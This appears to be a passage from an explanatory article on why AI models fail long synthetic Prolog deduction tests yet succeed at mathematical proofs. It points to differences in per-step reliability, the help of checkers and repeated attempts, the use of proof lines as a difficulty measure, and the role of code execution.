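One reason is that the two tasks differ in how reliable each step must be. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete about 90% of proofs with 100 steps, but only 0.4% of proofs with 5,604. The hard part of a mathematical proof is often finding the right idea, and the proof may need far fewer written steps than the largest Prolog problems. Proof software such as Lean can also fill in many of the routine steps.

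Checking makes an even bigger difference. A system that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of success if it can make ten independent attempts and a checker rejects the faulty ones. In the logic tests, the model gets no feedback when it overlooks a fact, and each wrong answer lowers the score. The mathematical results also came from an unreleased model, whereas the models in the Prolog test were released between February and April 2026. Newer models might do better on the same problems.

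Rameshkumar and colleagues tried to predict performance on real mathematics from their synthetic tests. They treated the number of lines in a published proof as comparable to lookahead. Half of the proofs in one large collection had at least about 16 lines, and models began to fail on the proof-planning task at about that much lookahead. Given what AI can now prove, the number of lines is evidently a poor measure of how hard a proof is for current systems.

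The failures are also weak evidence about models that can run code. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues in about half a second, and those problems are already valid programs, so a model would only have to pass them to the interpreter. If a problem were in ordinary English, the model would first have to translate every rule correctly, and the drop on detective stories suggests that translation could become the main source of errors. None of the main tests measured this, because they all had the models do the deductions themselves.
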